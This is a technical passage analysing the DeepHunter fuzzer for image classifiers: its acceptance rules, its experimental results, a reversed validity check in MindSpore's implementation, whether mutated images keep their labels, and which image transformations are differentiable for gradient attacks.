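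DeepHunter keeps the reference image fixed while pixel-value changes accumulate, so it always measures their total. Comparing each mutant with its immediate parent would solve the problem for later steps, but the image could then drift without limit, because each small change would pass no matter how many came before it.

For example, DeepHunter might start with an MNIST "7", which we assume has no pixels that reach the ends of the scale during mutation. It first rotates the image by 10 degrees, and the rotated "7" becomes the reference. It then brightens the whole image by 30 levels. All 784 pixels now differ from the reference, which is more than 15, so the limit of 51 levels applies. The change of 30 is within that limit, and DeepHunter accepts the mutant. If it then brightens the image by another 25 levels, it rejects the result, because the limit applies to the difference from the reference,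 which is now 55. It then tries other transformations, up to a fixed number of attempts. It can't rotate the image again, because this lineage has used its one affine step.

| Step | Pixels that differ from the reference | Largest difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 0 | 0 | Accepted; sets the reference |
| Brightness +30 | 784 | 30 | Accepted |
| Brightness +25 | 784 | 55 | Rejected |

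The first row also shows that the acceptance condition does not limit the affine step. Right after a rotation, the mutant and the reference are the same image, so their difference is zero whether the rotation was 10 degrees or 170. Only the range of angles, shifts and scales that the tester allows limits this step, so the validity of the affine mutants depends on how sensible that range is.

#### Mutation potential

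The power schedule uses the same reference image to estimate how much room a seed has left. It calls this the seed's mutation potential:

potential = β × 255 × size − (sum over all pixels of the absolute difference between seed and reference)

The rotated "7" starts with a potential of 0.2 × 255 × 784 = 39,984. The first brightness change uses up 30 × 784 = 23,520, leaving 16,464. (On a real MNIST image the change uses up somewhat less, because the white strokes are already close to 255 and can't get 30 levels brighter.) If the next step darkened the image by 10 levels, the difference from the reference would shrink to 20 levels and the potential would rise to 24,304.

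DeepHunter generates more mutants from seeds with more potential. If it divided 100 mutants between the freshly rotated "7" and its brightened descendant in proportion to their potential, the rotated "7" would get 71 and the descendant 29. This saves work because the acceptance condition would reject most mutants of a seed near its limit.

The potential is a rough measure. Suppose a seed differs from its reference in just 15 pixels, each by 255 levels. It has used only 3,825 of its 39,984 levels and seems to have over 90% of its room left. Yet if one more pixel changes, even slightly, the exemption for changing so few pixels no longer applies, and all 15 exceed the limit of 51. Nearly every brightness, contrast or blur mutation of this seed will therefore fail the acceptance condition, but the power schedule will keep assigning it many of them.

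### The preprint's experiments

The preprint tested DeepHunter on seven classifiers, including digit readers for MNIST, networks for CIFAR-10, and larger networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. It used six coverage criteria as feedback, and each run lasted 24 hours.

Mean k-multisection coverage rose from 28.8% for the starting images to 75.8% after fuzzing. Mean boundary coverage, which counts outputs beyond anything seen in training, rose from 0.4% to 10.8%. The fuzzer keeps images because they raise coverage, so these increases confirm that it works as designed but do not show whether the network has faults.

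The 10.8% is also hard to judge because the highest achievable boundary coverage can be well below 100%. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative output with zero. If a neuron's lowest output in training was zero, no image can push it lower, so half of that neuron's contribution to boundary coverage is unattainable.

Changing only the criterion that guided the search varied the number of failed tests almost threefold, from about 19,500 to about 54,200. Each failed test is one image, and many of the failures may stem from the same weakness. A network that fails on one "7" at a certain tilt will probably fail on dozens of slightly brighter, darker or noisier versions of it.

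For ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, the preprint reports a zero under neuron coverage. This probably reflects the criterion more than the classifier, since Odena and Goodfellow criticised neuron coverage for filling up too quickly. If the starting images already activate every reachable neuron, every mutant fails the coverage check and nothing returns to the pool. The fuzzer can then make only first-generation mutants, and never builds the longer chains that lead to failures like the "3" among the dots. Under k-multisection coverage, the same network still has many sections left to fill, so the search can continue.

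### The comparisons with TensorFuzz and DeepTest

The 2019 papers added comparisons with other fuzzers. In the ISSTA programme, Xie and colleagues reported that DeepHunter "significantly outperforms" TensorFuzz and DeepTest in coverage and in the number and diversity of defects found. They used five coverage criteria, one fewer than in the preprint, and the four seed-selection strategies.

The tool paper has a smaller experiment with exact counts. For each of two classifiers, LeNet-4 and ResNet-20, Xie and colleagues picked 500 correctly classified test images at random and ran 2,000 iterations. At about 0.24 seconds per iteration on LeNet-4, such a run takes some eight minutes. The counts of failed tests are for LeNet-4 only:

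| Feedback | Seed selection | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Frequency-aware (DeepHunter) | 2,096 |
| Top-k coverage | Frequency-aware | 2,032 |
| Strong activation coverage | Frequency-aware | 1,858 |
| Boundary coverage | Frequency-aware | 1,743 |
| k-multisection coverage | Frequency-aware | 1,124 |
| Neuron coverage | Uniform | 2,030 |
| Neuron coverage | As in TensorFuzz | 680 |
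| Neuron coverage | As in DeepTest | 677 |
| None (random testing) | – | 390 |

DeepHunter found about three times as many failed tests as the versions named after TensorFuzz and DeepTest. These versions are DeepHunter with a different rule for picking seeds, so the experiment compares seed selection rules rather than the complete tools.

Among the selection rules, preferring recent seeds did badly, while picking seeds uniformly did almost as well as the frequency rule (2,030 against 2,096). That 3% gap is too small to show that counting how often each seed has been picked helps, since the figures may come from a single run of a random process. Spreading the effort over many seeds does seem to help. The ISSTA programme had a similar finding, that diversity in seed selection matters more than recency.

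The number of failed tests also doesn't follow coverage closely. With k-multisection coverage as feedback, random testing reached higher coverage than the TensorFuzz and DeepTest strategies on both classifiers, which the researchers call surprising. Yet on LeNet-4, with neuron coverage as feedback, those two strategies found more failed tests than random testing. K-multisection coverage, the finest-grained of the five criteria, led to the fewest failed tests, possibly because almost any mutant covers some new section and the fuzzer therefore keeps nearly every mutant.

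These results all come from one small digit classifier. The 2,096 failed tests also came from only 500 starting images, an average of more than four per image, so a large share must be repeated failures on the same starting images. The evidence on coverage is somewhat broader. The project's page *Coverage Improvement Results* has curves for LeNet-1, LeNet-5, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, averaged over ten runs.

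The published abstract of the ISSTA paper is more cautious than the one in the conference programme. In the published version, Xie and colleagues drop the word "significantly" from the comparison, write that diversity "generally weighs more" than recency, and report that "up to" 98% of mutants are valid, rather than simply 98%.

### Finding differences after quantization

Like TensorFuzz, DeepHunter can look for mutants on which a network and its quantized version disagree. Quantization changes each score only a little, so the two versions disagree mostly on images where the top two scores are nearly equal. Suppose the original network gives "4" a score of 2.301 and "9" a score of 2.300. If rounding lowers only the score for "4", by 0.002, the label changes to "9". Ordinary test images rarely come this close to a tie, so a test set can contain no disagreements, as in the TensorFuzz experiment.

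The preprint reports that DeepHunter found such disagreements. In the ISSTA programme, Xie and colleagues added that DeepHunter, when guided by the criteria for corner-case regions (boundary coverage and strong activation coverage), caught "4x more defects than TensorFuzz" in MobileNet, a compact classifier designed for phones. The published abstract omits this figure, which applies only to MobileNet, and calls DeepHunter "useful" for the purpose, but it still says that the corner-case criteria were the ones that helped. In the LeNet-4 experiment, by contrast, neuron coverage led to the most failed tests, so the best criterion may depend on the kind of defect the tester is looking for.

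### MindSpore's fuzzer

The fuzzing module in Huawei's MindSpore framework cites the ISSTA paper as its basis. It has the same eight transformations in the same two groups, and its design page lists k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage as feedback. As of release 1.5, its code differs from DeepHunter in several ways that affect the results.

Some of the differences are simplifications. MindSpore picks a seed at random, makes 20 mutants from it by default and then deletes it from the list, so it needs neither a frequency rule nor a power schedule. It also doesn't keep batches of seeds in a pool.

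MindSpore adds three gradient-based attacks to the eight transformations. The user can choose FGSM, PGD and an iterative method that uses momentum as mutations. A single lineage can therefore contain an attack and several changes of brightness or blur. An attack counts as the one-off step, as an affine transformation does, and only pixel-value transformations can follow that step, so MindSpore never applies an attack to an image that it has already rotated.

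The most consequential difference is in the acceptance condition. The comment in the code describes the rule as in the paper: a mutant is valid if few pixels have changed, and otherwise the largest change must stay below the limit. The code beneath the comment does the reverse. If more than 2% of the pixel values have changed, it requires only that the largest change be below 256, which is true of any two images on a scale from 0 to 255. If 2% or fewer have changed, it applies the limit of 51. For a single change to a 28-by-28 image, the two rules compare as follows:

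| Change | DeepHunter's rule | MindSpore's code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels by 30 levels | Accept | Accept |
| 10 pixels by 200 levels | Accept | Reject |
| All 784 pixels by 30 levels | Accept | Accept |
| All 784 pixels by 200 levels | Reject | Accept |

The code thus rejects an image with a few bright specks and accepts one that has turned almost entirely white. If the user has scaled the pixel values from 0 to 1, as is common, no difference can exceed 1, so the check accepts everything. The reversal is also in the later development version, MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing*, which has the same lines.

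Swapping the two limits back would not be enough to restore DeepHunter's behaviour, because MindSpore compares each mutant with its parent and keeps no reference image. With the limits in the right order, it would reject most rotations and shifts, the problem that led Xie and colleagues to introduce the reference. It would also let brightness changes accumulate. In the example of the "7", the second change leaves the image 55 levels from the reference, so DeepHunter rejects it, but only 25 levels from its parent, so MindSpore would accept it.

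Release 1.5 also adds a mutant to the list of seeds whenever it raises coverage, without checking whether the network classified it correctly. MindSpore's design page for release 1.8 describes the same loop as DeepHunter, which keeps misclassified mutants out of the queue. When a misclassified image becomes a seed, the network will misclassify many of its mutants too. One failure can then become dozens in the fuzzer's report, which gives the network's accuracy over all the mutants. A low accuracy may therefore mean that the network is fragile, that the mutants are no longer recognisable, or that the fuzzer kept mutating images the network had already misclassified.

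## Whether the mutated images keep their labels

A failed test reveals a defect only if the mutant is valid. Xie and colleagues report that "up to" 98% of mutants are valid, which must be the best of several results. Their published abstract doesn't include the other results, the number of images, or who judged them.

The ratio also covers all mutants, but a developer looks only at the failed tests. Invalid mutants, such as a "6" turned into a "9", tend to fail, so the failed tests can contain a much larger share of invalid images than the full set of mutants.

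Some mutants are hard to judge, such as the MNIST "3" that DeepHunter gradually surrounded with dots. According to *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, some images in its chains differ in ways the eye can't see. A judge who compared each image with the one before it might accept every step, but the comparison that matters is between the last image and the first. In the last image, one person might see a "3" in a dotted frame, and another a badly printed "0" with something inside it. If people disagree about the image, the network's wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect.

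### What people accept and what automatic checks accept

Riccio and Tonella ran the largest human check for *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), recruiting 220 people to judge images from five generators, not including DeepHunter. On average, the judges accepted 96% of the MNIST images. The figure was 15% lower for SVHN, a set of small, blurry photographs of house numbers, probably because such images are hard to read even before a tool alters them.

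These percentages probably overstate how many images keep their labels. Riccio and Tonella excluded the doubtful images, on which the judges disagreed. They also counted any image in the classifier's domain as valid, so a "6" that had become a clear "9" could pass. They found that the tools did not always preserve the expected label.

Automatic checks take less work than human review, but their results can be very different. DLFuzz, one of the five tools, uses gradients to change pixels slightly, and people accepted at least 96% of its images on every dataset. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) checked DLFuzz's images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It counted an image as invalid if the VAE gave it a low probability of reconstruction. For three MNIST classifiers, 36% to 46%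 of DLFuzz's images were invalid, and for a fourth, less than 1% were.

The two studies judged different sets of images, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide. The gap probably arises because clean MNIST digits don't contain faint pixel noise, so a VAE trained on them may rebuild a noisy digit badly and reject it, even though a person can read it easily. A VAE can also make the opposite mistake and accept a "6" that has become a "9", because the training set contains many nines.

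### DeepHunter and three other generators

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared DeepHunter with three tools that work differently:

- DeepFault looks for neurons that seem linked to misclassification, then changes the image to activate them more strongly.
- AdvGAN trains a second network to produce perturbations that make the classifier fail.
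- SinVAD searches among the images that a VAE can generate.

They ran all four on LeNet-5 with MNIST, VGG16 with CIFAR-10, and EfficientNetB3 with ImageNet. The first two pairs use very small images, and the third uses photographs of 300 by 300 pixels. Each experiment started from 1,000 correctly classified images, divided into ten groups of 100. For DeepHunter, the researchers averaged the results over six coverage criteria.

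They measured the defect detection rate, which is the share of original images from which the tool produced at least one failed test. They also measured the attack success rate, which is the share of all generated images that the network misclassified. If a tool makes 20 mutants from each of 100 images, and one mutant of each image fails, the detection rate is 100% and the success rate is 5%.

For naturalness, they used LPIPS, which passes the original and the mutant through another image classifier, AlexNet, and compares the features it computes for each. A lower value means that the two images are more alike. Each cell below gives the detection rate, the success rate and the LPIPS value:

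| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 38.24% / 0.45 | 72.04% / 5.97% / 0.23 | 34.0% / 2.27% / 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.17 | 90.0% / 90.0% / 0.61 | 42.6% / 42.6% / 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 99.1% / 0.12 | 83.8% / 83.8% / 0.29 | 32.0% / 32.0% / 0.30 |
| SinVAD | 89.0% / 89.0% / 0.29 | 52.3% / 80.2% / 0.56 | 100% / 100% / 0.94 |

DeepHunter ranked third in detection rate on all three datasets. Its mutants were the closest to their originals on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but the furthest on MNIST. It was slow on large images, taking 1,080 seconds per image on ImageNet compared with 2.15 on MNIST.

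SinVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is worthless because the images it produced were invalid, and some were black, yet a ranking by failures alone would put it first. Riccio and Tonella's judges had also accepted only 60% of SinVAD's ImageNet images and agreed with each other on just half of them.

DeepHunter's 98% validity ratio may be ample for testing an MNIST classifier that often fails, but far too low for a network that seldom does. If 2% of the mutants are invalid and the network "fails" on all of them, invalid images would make up about 5% of the failed tests at the MNIST success rate of 38.24%, about a third at the CIFAR-10 rate of 5.97%, and almost nine tenths at the ImageNet rate of 2.27%. These are worst cases, and they combine a validity ratio from one paper with failure rates from another.

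Mzoughi and colleagues used no human judges, and LPIPS can't fully replace them because it measures how much an image has changed, while validity depends on whether the change affects the label. Changing a few pixels can alter the label, and a large change in brightness may leave the digit clear. The researchers call for better measures of naturalness and warn that other existing measures might contradict theirs.

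Their explanation of DeepHunter's results on MNIST is also doubtful. They attribute its moderate failure rate to the small size of its changes, yet by LPIPS its changes were the largest of the four. They also report that tools which find more failures tend to produce less natural images, but on MNIST, AdvGAN found the most failures and produced the most natural images.

Mzoughi and colleagues' measure of diversity is even weaker. It is the standard deviation of the L2 distances between the mutants and their originals. A tool that only brightened images, by widely varying amounts, would score well, while one that alternated between rotation and blur would score zero if all its changes had the same L2 distance. They call DeepHunter the most reliable tool on this measure, but the result shows only that the sizes of its changes vary.

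### How each family can destroy a label

Affine transformations can turn one digit into another or move it out of view. A shear of 1.0 slants an upright "1" to 45 degrees, so it looks like a slash. A digit 20 pixels wide, centered in a 28-pixel frame, has a four-pixel margin on each side, so a horizontal shift of eight pixels cuts off its outer four columns. Some digits are still recognizable after this, but a "6" that has lost its loop may look like a "1".

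The safe range of rotation angles also depends on the label. Half a turn makes a "6" look like a "9", while an "8" still looks like an "8". If a fuzzer uses one range for all ten digits, that range must be narrow enough for the digit whose label changes at the smallest angle, or some of the failed tests will be invalid.

Pixel-value transformations leave the shape in place but can hide it. Low contrast makes a stroke fade into the background, and noise or blur can fill the gaps that distinguish one digit from another. DeepHunter's acceptance condition limits this damage, and it works especially well on MNIST. With MindSpore's limit of 51 levels, a pure white stroke stays above 204 and a black background stays below 51, so the stroke remains easy to see. (The exemption for changes to very few pixels is the exception.)

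The same limit gives less protection in a photograph. Suppose a distant bird is a few pixels across and has a grey level of 120, against a sky at 140. Noise of up to 50 levels in either direction can hide that 20-level difference, and the acceptance condition would pass the mutant even though nobody could find the bird.

### Why pixel distances fail for moved images

Pixel distances don't put affine mutants in a sensible order. If a black 28-by-28 image contains one white vertical stroke, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, moving the stroke one pixel left turns 20 pixels white and 20 black. The L2 distance is then 255 × √40, or about 1,613.

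Other changes to the same image compare as follows:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten by 50 levels | 724 | 1,345 | 50 |
| Shift the stroke by 1 pixel | 40 | 1,613 | 255 |
| Shift it by 2 pixels | 80 | 2,281 | 255 |
| Shift it by 3 pixels or more, within the frame | 120 | 2,793 | 255 |
| Push it out of the frame, or erase it | 60 | 1,975 | 255 |

Shifting the stroke by two pixels, which a person would barely notice, gives a larger L0 and L2 distance than erasing it. From three pixels on, the old and new positions no longer overlap, so the distances stop growing. L0 and L2 fall when the stroke leaves the frame and the image goes black. L-infinity is 255 in all four cases, so it can't distinguish shifts that preserve the label from shifts that destroy it.

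No threshold on these distances can fix the problem, because any limit loose enough to allow the two-pixel shift also allows the black image. DeepHunter's reference image avoids this problem only for the steps after the affine transformation.

L2 distance can also make comparisons between tools misleading. On ImageNet, Mzoughi and colleagues found an average L2 change of 12.26 for DeepHunter and 1.28 for AdvGAN on their scale, yet DeepHunter's images were closer to their originals by LPIPS. Rotations and shifts may partly explain this, as may uniform brightness changes, which add up to a large L2 distance without obscuring anything in the image.

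### How later tools limited the risk

*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) keeps DeepHunter's rule of one affine transformation per mutant, for much the same reason, and applies it last. It first applies a series of pixel-value transformations (contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and random perturbations) and saves the result as one mutant. It then applies translation, scaling, shear and rotation separately to that mutant to make four more.

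They added two safeguards. The first is a range for each setting, which they tuned by hand while checking whether the images kept their meaning. The ranges limit rotations in degrees and shifts in pixels, which avoids the problem with pixel distances. However, someone has to tune the ranges for every new dataset, and the result depends on that person's judgement.

The second safeguard is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images. DeepEvolution rejects a mutant if its SSIM falls below a threshold, which the researchers also tuned. SSIM describes changes in light or contrast better than L-infinity does. But it compares the same positions in both images, so, like L-infinity, it can indicate a large change when a digit has only moved.

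DeepEvolution searches for settings that raise neuron coverage, using seven algorithms modelled on swarms and animal behaviour. Depending on the algorithm, it found 378 to 1,702 failed tests from 50 MNIST images and 317 to 1,533 from 50 CIFAR-10 images, both on small classifiers. The counts also depend on the hand-tuned ranges and the SSIM threshold, because looser settings let through more extreme images. In a separate test on a quantized MNIST classifier, with the same number of mutants per image, DeepEvolution found 24 to 71 disagreements from 50 images and TensorFuzz found 8.

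Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped affine transformations because they "may render images unrecognizable". Their tool tries to raise coverage on three criteria at once and changes only contrast, blur and brightness. It divides the image into regions and picks which ones to change, since changing the whole image affects more pixels and is more likely to alter the image's meaning. It also applies DeepHunter's limits on L0 and L-infinity. Li and colleagues report coverage gains of about 40% on small LeNet networks and about 12% on VGG16.

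Without affine transformations, pixel distances are a more reasonable check, because every pixel stays in place. But the tool then can't detect a network that classifies upright digits well and fails on tilted ones. Changing single regions is also risky, because brightening a patch adds edges, and an edge in the wrong place can look like part of a digit.

*FuzzInsight* went the other way and dropped the pixel limits, which leaves the ranges of the transformations to keep the images valid.

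## Which of the transformations are differentiable

Yang and colleagues classify contrast, brightness, altered pixel values and noise as differentiable, and translation, scaling, shear, rotation and blur as non-differentiable. They list nine transformations and DeepHunter lists eight, because they separate altered pixel values from noise. They write that FGSM and PGD "cannot perform" rotation or blurring.

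A function is differentiable at a point if it has a single definite slope there. A kink in its graph, where the slope on the left differs from the slope on the right, breaks this, and so does a jump. An image transformation has two inputs, the image and a parameter such as the angle, and it can be smooth in one but not in the other. The word "differentiable" therefore runs together three separate questions:

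- Does the output change smoothly when the pixels of the input change? An attack needs this if it adjusts the original image and the transformation comes between that image and the network.
- Does the output change smoothly when the parameter changes? A tester needs this to follow a slope toward the most harmful angle, shift or contrast factor.
- Can FGSM or PGD produce the transformed image within its limit on each pixel? This depends on how far the pixel values move, so calculus can't answer it.

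### Changes to each pixel in place

Write x for the value of a pixel and y for its value after the transformation. The four transformations in the differentiable group are then:

- Brightness: y = x + b
- Contrast: y = c · x
- Noise: y = x + σz, where z is a random number drawn for that pixel and σ sets the strength
- Altered pixel values: y = x + d at the chosen pixels, and y = x elsewhere

All four transformations are differentiable with respect to the pixels. If an input pixel x rises by one level, the output y rises by c levels under contrast and by one level under the others. The derivatives of y with respect to the parameters are 1 for b, x for c and z for σ. For any single draw of the noise, y is linear in σ, although a fuzzer draws new random numbers for every mutant. Only the choice of which pixels to alter is not differentiable, since a pixel is either chosen or not.

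Clipping and rounding make brightness adjustment non-differentiable at some points. Pixel values in an image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding b = 30 to a pixel of 240 gives 270, which the program clips to 255. For this pixel, the slope with respect to b is zero above b = 15 because extra brightness has no effect. Rounding makes the pixel value a step function of b, with zero slope on each step and a jump between steps. For example, adding 0.4 to a pixel of 50 still gives 50 after rounding.

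Increasing the contrast is a differentiable transformation, but on MNIST its slope with respect to the contrast factor is zero at most pixels of a typical digit. Black pixels stay at 0 whatever the factor, and clipping keeps white pixels at 255, so a factor above 1 changes only the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes.

### Blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. For a single row of pixels, the formula is

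yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · xᵢ₊ⱼ

where wⱼ is proportional to exp(−j²/2σ²) and the weights add up to 1. The weights depend on σ, the width of the blur, and on nothing in the image. The output is therefore linear in the pixels, and its slope with respect to a neighbour is that neighbour's weight. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the middle pixel of the row [10, 50, 70] becomes 45, and it rises by 0.25 if the left pixel rises by 1. The weights also change smoothly with σ, so Gaussian blur is differentiable in both the pixels and the parameter.

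Median blur takes the middle value of the neighbourhood instead, which is 50 for the same row. If the middle pixel rises from 50, the output rises with it until both reach 70. Beyond that, the right pixel is the median and the output stays at 70, so the output has a kink at that point. The window size is a whole number of pixels, so the output has no derivative with respect to it. Whether "blur" is differentiable depends on the filter, and DeepTest alone used four.

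### Moving the image

*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) is the main source for gradients through a rotation. It describes a classifier that learns to straighten or crop its input before classifying it. One part of the network selects the transformation, and the only training signal comes from the class labels, so the gradient of the loss has to pass back through the transformation to reach that part.

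They work backwards from the output. For each output pixel at (x, y), they compute the point (u, v) in the input from which its value comes:

u = θ₁₁x + θ₁₂y + θ₁₃

v = θ₂₁x + θ₂₂y + θ₂₃

The six numbers θ play the same part as the six constants in DeepHunter's affine transformations. A rotation about the centre sets θ₁₁, θ₁₂, θ₂₁ and θ₂₂ to sines and cosines of the angle. The point (u, v) usually falls between pixels, so a program needs a rule for reading a value there. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones. With P(m, n) for the input pixel in column m and row n, the output value is

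V = Σₘ Σₙ P(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − n|)

Rotation with bilinear interpolation is linear in the pixel values, as Gaussian blur is, because the interpolation weights depend on the position of the sampled point (u, v) but not on the pixel values. The derivative with respect to the rotation angle θ comes from the chain rule, since a small change in θ moves (u, v), which changes the weights.

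#### A row of three pixels

Take the row [10, 50, 70] again and shift it by s pixels, with positive s to the right. Linear interpolation gives the middle pixel these values:

50 − 40s, for s from 0 to 1

50 − 20s, for s from −1 to 0

A shift to the right mixes in the left neighbour, which is 40 levels darker, and a shift to the left mixes in the right neighbour, which is 20 levels brighter. Nearest-neighbour sampling, the other common rule, copies the closest pixel without averaging:

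| Shift s | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 70 | 62 | 54 | 50 | 42 | 26 | 10 |
| Nearest neighbour | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

With linear interpolation, the slope is −20 to the left of zero and −40 to the right, so there is a kink at s = 0. This is awkward because s = 0 is the unaltered image, where a search normally starts. All the other pixels have their kinks at the same point.

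Jaderberg and colleagues handle kinks with a sub-gradient, a substitute slope for points that have no single slope. A sensible substitute here would lie between −40 and −20. Their printed formula gives −50, because at a whole-number position it uses only the pixel there and ignores both neighbours. A program can avoid the problem by always taking the difference between two adjacent pixels, or by starting the search from a small random shift.

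With nearest-neighbour sampling, the output has zero slope in s almost everywhere and jumps when a sampling point crosses the midpoint between two pixels, so the gradient is no use for searching over s. Shifts by whole pixels have no slope in the shift, because it takes only integer values. Both transformations are still linear in the pixel values, since each output pixel is a copy of an input pixel.

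Rotation with interpolation changes the image smoothly with the angle, except at many kinks. The source point of a pixel 10 columns from the centre moves by about 0.17 pixels per degree, so it crosses a row or column of the input every few degrees, and the pixel's value has a kink at each crossing. Other pixels have kinks at other angles.

#### When the slope misleads

Gradient-based training works despite these kinks, at least on small digits. On randomly rotated MNIST images, Jaderberg and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.2% for an ordinary convolutional network and as little as 0.7% for one of the same size with a spatial transformer. The network received no rotation angles during training, so it must have learned to choose its transformations from gradients that passed through the interpolation.

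Even when a slope exists, it can be a poor guide. Suppose four adjacent pixels have the values 100, 110, 20 and 20, from left to right. The slope at the first pixel is +10, which suggests that sampling further right gives a brighter result, but sampling two pixels further right makes the result 80 levels darker. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) attributes this weakness to bilinear interpolation using only the four closest pixels. The problem is worst when the transformation shrinks the image a lot, because neighbouring output pixels then come from input pixels that are far apart.

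Their remedy is to sample eight extra points at random around each point, fit a linear function to the values by least squares, and use its slope. In a classifier that first aligns its input, this cut the error rate by a relative 14.6% at full image size. When the image was shrunk by a factor of four, the error rate was 4.86%, almost the same as the 4.85% at full size.

### What a pixel attack can produce

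PGD can change each pixel's value independently by up to ε, so in principle it can produce any image within that limit, whatever transformation a person would use to describe the change. On a scale from 0 to 255, Yang and colleagues set ε to 76.5 for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10, 8 for SVHN and 16 for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

Brightness is a differentiable transformation, but PGD can change it by 30 levels on only one of the four datasets, MNIST. DeepHunter could accept the same change on all four if its limit is 51 levels, as in MindSpore's version.

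Some transformations in the non-differentiable group, on the other hand, are within reach if they are slight. Take the white stroke from the previous section, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall on a black background, and suppose it stands in the centre of the image:

- A sideways shift of s pixels with interpolation changes the edge pixels by 255s levels. PGD can imitate a shift of up to 0.3 pixels.
- A rotation of 1.5 degrees changes no pixel by more than about 70 levels, so PGD can imitate that too. A rotation of 2 degrees is already too much.
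- A mild Gaussian blur, with weights of 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15 in both directions, changes no pixel by more than 71 levels, which is within the limit.

How much a transformation changes pixel values also depends on the image. In a soft photograph where adjacent pixels never differ by more than 5 levels, a one-pixel shift along the rows changes no pixel by more than 5 levels, which is within even the SVHN limit.

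PGD would not necessarily produce such an image. FGSM's single step changes brightness uniformly only if the gradient has the same sign at every pixel, which is very unlikely with 784 pixels. PGD can produce a wider range of perturbations, but it also moves in whichever direction raises the loss, and nothing in the method favors a brightness change.

The table below gives the answers to all three questions, leaving aside clipping and rounding. The last column is the group in the 2022 replication:

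| Transformation | Output pixel | Smooth in the pixels? | Smooth in the parameter? | Within the limit ε of FGSM or PGD? | 2022 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | x + b | Yes | Yes | If b is at most ε in size | Differentiable |
| Contrast | c · x | Yes | Yes | If (c − 1) · x is at most ε in size at every pixel | Differentiable |
| Noise | x + σz | Yes | Yes, for a fixed draw of z | If σz is at most ε in size at every pixel | Differentiable |
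| Altered pixel values | x + d at chosen pixels | Yes | In d, but not in the choice of pixels | If d is at most ε in size | Differentiable |
| Gaussian blur | Weighted average of neighbours | Yes | Yes | If the blur is mild or the edges are soft | Non-differentiable |
| Median blur | Middle value of neighbours | With kinks | No | If the blur is mild or the edges are soft | Non-differentiable |
| Translation, scaling, shear, rotation (bilinear) | Weighted average of four pixels | Yes | With kinks | If the movement is tiny or the image is soft | Non-differentiable |
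| The same four (nearest neighbour) | Copy of one pixel | Yes | No, flat with jumps | If each copied value is within ε of the value it replaces | Non-differentiable |

### Why blur changed groups

Gaussian blur, brightness and contrast are all differentiable in the mathematical sense, and interpolated rotation is differentiable except at kinks. The 2022 grouping instead reflects which input pixels affect each output pixel. In its differentiable group, each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same position, while in its non-differentiable group, an output pixel also depends on neighbouring pixels or pixels elsewhere in the image.

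FGSM and PGD likewise add a value to each pixel without moving it, and Yang and colleagues describe differentiable transformations as "directly changing pixel values". Their grouping therefore sorts the transformations by how closely they resemble what FGSM and PGD do in practice.

Xie and colleagues had sorted by movement instead, and blur mixes neighbouring pixels without moving the content of the picture.

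The 2022 grouping doesn't follow the mathematical definition, so comparing DH-D with DH-N can't isolate the effect of differentiability. It compares changes to single pixels with changes that involve several pixels. Gaussian blur and interpolated rotation would be in the wrong group for a test of differentiability.

### Gradients for a transformation's parameter

A tester who has the network's weights can steer any transformation with a usable slope in its parameter. Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss at pixel i, which FGSM also computes, and p for the parameter. The chain rule gives

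∂L/∂p = Σᵢ gᵢ · ∂yᵢ/∂p

Suppose the gradient for the row [10, 50, 70] is (0.02, −0.05, 0.01) and the row has black pixels on both sides. The same gradient gives a direction for three different transformations:

| Transformation | Slopes of the three pixels | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1, 1, 1 | −0.02 per level |
| Contrast, from c = 1 | 10, 50, 70 | −1.6 per unit of c |
| Shift to the right | −10, −40, −20 | +1.6 per pixel |

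Darkening the row, lowering its contrast or shifting it to the right would raise the loss. Darkening it by 10 levels would add about 0.2, and shifting it right by a tenth of a pixel would add about 0.16.

DeepXplore (Pei et al., 2017) already used this idea for brightness. Its lighting constraint allows only changes that add the same amount to every pixel, and it brightens or darkens the image according to the sign of the average gradient. The average gradient is the brightness slope in the table divided by the number of pixels, so DeepXplore in effect follows the derivative with respect to b. One of its other two image constraints places a rectangle over the image to imitate an obstruction, and the other scatters small dark patches on it to imitate dirt on the lens.

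*Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria* (Gao and Han, 2019) extended DeepXplore to transformations that gradient methods supposedly can't handle. It used the gradient of the loss to set the translation distance, scaling factor, rotation angle and Gaussian blur σ. A gradient-driven tool can therefore rotate and blur images, even though standard FGSM and PGD don't.

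Their method for blur is doubtful, though. They set σ to the average gradient times a step size. The average gradient indicates whether a brighter or darker image would raise the loss, but not whether a blurrier one would. They would need the derivative of each pixel with respect to σ for that, as in the chain rule above. They write that their affine transformations reached the best effect in a few iterations, but they give no figures.

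### Raising coverage by gradient ascent

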